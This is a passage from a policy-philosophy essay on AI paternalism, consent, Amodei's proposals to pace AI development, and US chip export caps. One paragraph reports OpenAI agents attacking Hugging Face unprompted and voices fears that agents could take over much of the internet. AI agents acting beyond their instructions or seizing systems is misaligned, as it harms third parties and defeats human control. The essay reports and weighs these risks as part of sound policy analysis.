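Suppliers must also decide whose consent counts. A government may welcome a powerful model because it wants to watch its opponents, or refuse one because it fears a free press. A supplier cannot infer from either decision what the population wants, especially if people cannot vote the government out. Elected governments have a much better claim to speak for their people, but even they can consent on behalf of a minority that the technology will harm. A supplier can reduce this problem by consulting local doctors, journalists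 and minority organisations, as well as ministers, about a planned release.

### When everyone is unready

Mill thought his own nation had reached maturity long before, but Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, does not claim this of his. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that it is deeply unclear whether humanity's social, political and technological systems "possess the maturity to wield" the power that AI will bring. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published that June, he compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

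These claims are collective because they concern systems rather than anyone's intelligence. They also apply to every society, so they are not an insult to one people by comparison with another. They weaken the case for a guardian, too. A child can have a guardian because some adults are competent, but if no society is mature, none is qualified to take charge of the rest.

In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that developers check and restrain one another and improve their models more slowly, so that safety work can keep up. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the same access as its employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

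His two main reasons are that AI is increasingly helping to build its successors and that, in July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being instructed to. He notes that less serious incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and fears that a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. Both reasons concern harm to others, and they apply to every company that trains such models.

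Slower progress still harms people who never endangered anyone. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a slowdown delays a treatment, patients with incurable diseases today could miss it in the same way, and some of them would accept more risk for themselves. But they cannot accept it for everyone else who uses the internet, and they cannot be exempted individually, because a model that exists for one patient can escape or be stolen. If Amodei is right about the danger, being competent to judge their own risks does not entitle these patients to block a slowdown.

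It does give them a claim to take part in the decision. Amodei agrees that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", and sees more time for public debate as one benefit of slowing down. But "society" could mean one country or the whole world. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, an article in an Indian newspaper, asks whether other countries will have any say if the United States and China set the pace. About 4 per cent of the world's people live in the United States, so the other 96 per cent would have no vote even on a US law that every American supported.

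Whether people in other countries can object to a law that slows AI development depends on what the law does. If the United States makes its own companies slow down, it restricts Americans and reduces a danger to everybody. Few countries think they need foreign permission to regulate their own factories. People in Brazil may have to wait longer for a better model, but nobody is stopping them from building their own.

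The objection is stronger if the United States also stops others from catching up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei supports restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He argues that slowing down must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he proposes American legislation with outside audits and speed limits, and still wants to keep export controls. So everyone would be judged unready, but some countries would keep the most advanced AI while they all matured.

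Amodei's reason is that authoritarian governments could use AI to seize power. This is a serious concern about harm to others, and China's treatment of its critics gives it some support. But it applies to a government rather than to 1.4 billion people, most of whom had no part in choosing it. A Chinese cancer researcher who cannot get enough computing power is harmed by a restriction aimed at her rulers. A defender would answer that the chips are hard to trace and her rulers could take them from her, much like the argument about companies under Chinese law.

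*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, doubts that chip controls would work. It cites a mathematical model of a race between two countries, in which the leader may pause while the other sprints to overtake it. In this model, the trailing country stops sprinting when it fears a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. A model with two players and four quantities cannot settle the question, but it suggests that sharing evidence of accidents with Beijing may be more useful than Amodei's critics or supporters have assumed.

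Other people object to who is making the proposal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks why the AI industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* went further and accused Amodei of trying to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

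A proposal can be right even if the company making it stands to benefit. Anthropic would give something up by slowing down, and letting in outside evaluators exposes it to criticism. But a leading company that asks everyone to slow down may keep its lead, so others have good reason not to take its word for how long the slowdown should last. Amodei's evaluators could provide some independent evidence about the right length, as long as the companies cannot choose or dismiss them at will.

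Applying the same judgment to everyone removes the insult of calling one people immature, but people can still object that they had no part in choosing who decides. If a few companies or governments set the limits, hold the models and judge when the danger has passed, a competent person in any country may say that they are treating her as a ward. She has more reason to say so if they also prevent her country from doing its own work than if they restrict only theirs.

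### The chip caps and the six conditions

The January 2025 rule's cap on middle-group countries was not paternalist, but someone might now defend it on paternalist grounds by saying that it would have given countries with weak institutions time to prepare. The cap would then have to meet the six conditions for a paternalist rule over a population.

The people under the cap had not authorised it. The Bureau invited comments after issuing the rule, but commenters had no vote on it, and Indians and Kenyans had not chosen the officials who would read the comments. The United States limited where American companies could build data centres abroad, but it did not cap its own supply of chips.

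The rule set quantities until the end of 2027 and gave no date for any country to leave its group. A government could raise its limit by agreeing with Washington on security and export controls, so a higher limit would have depended on the government's co-operation rather than its people's ability to use AI.

The rule's best feature was that it allowed companies to be assessed individually. A company in India could apply for approval and, if approved, buy far more than the country's basic cap allowed. To pass, it needed secure buildings, reliable customers and limited ties to China. These requirements were sensible given the rule's real purpose, but they would have been almost irrelevant to whether a company could use AI well for its own good.

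American officials would have judged both the companies and whether the cap was still needed, with no outside body to overrule them. The United States also stood to gain from its lead in AI for as long as other countries had fewer chips. The rule had a downside for the United States too, since Nvidia expected to lose sales and opposed it, but a government that wants to stay ahead of other countries is a poor judge of when they are ready.

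The cap therefore fails as a paternalist measure. It did offer exemptions, but they tested for the wrong thing. This failure does not refute the reason its makers gave for the cap. A state may stop dangerous goods from reaching an enemy without a vote among the enemy's neighbours, and it may keep some advantage for itself in doing so. But it still owes the neighbours some evidence of the danger, and a fair hearing for any buyer who says he is not part of it. Under the 2025 rule, a university in Nairobi that wanted to place a large order would have had to seek that hearing from the same bureau that had capped Kenya.
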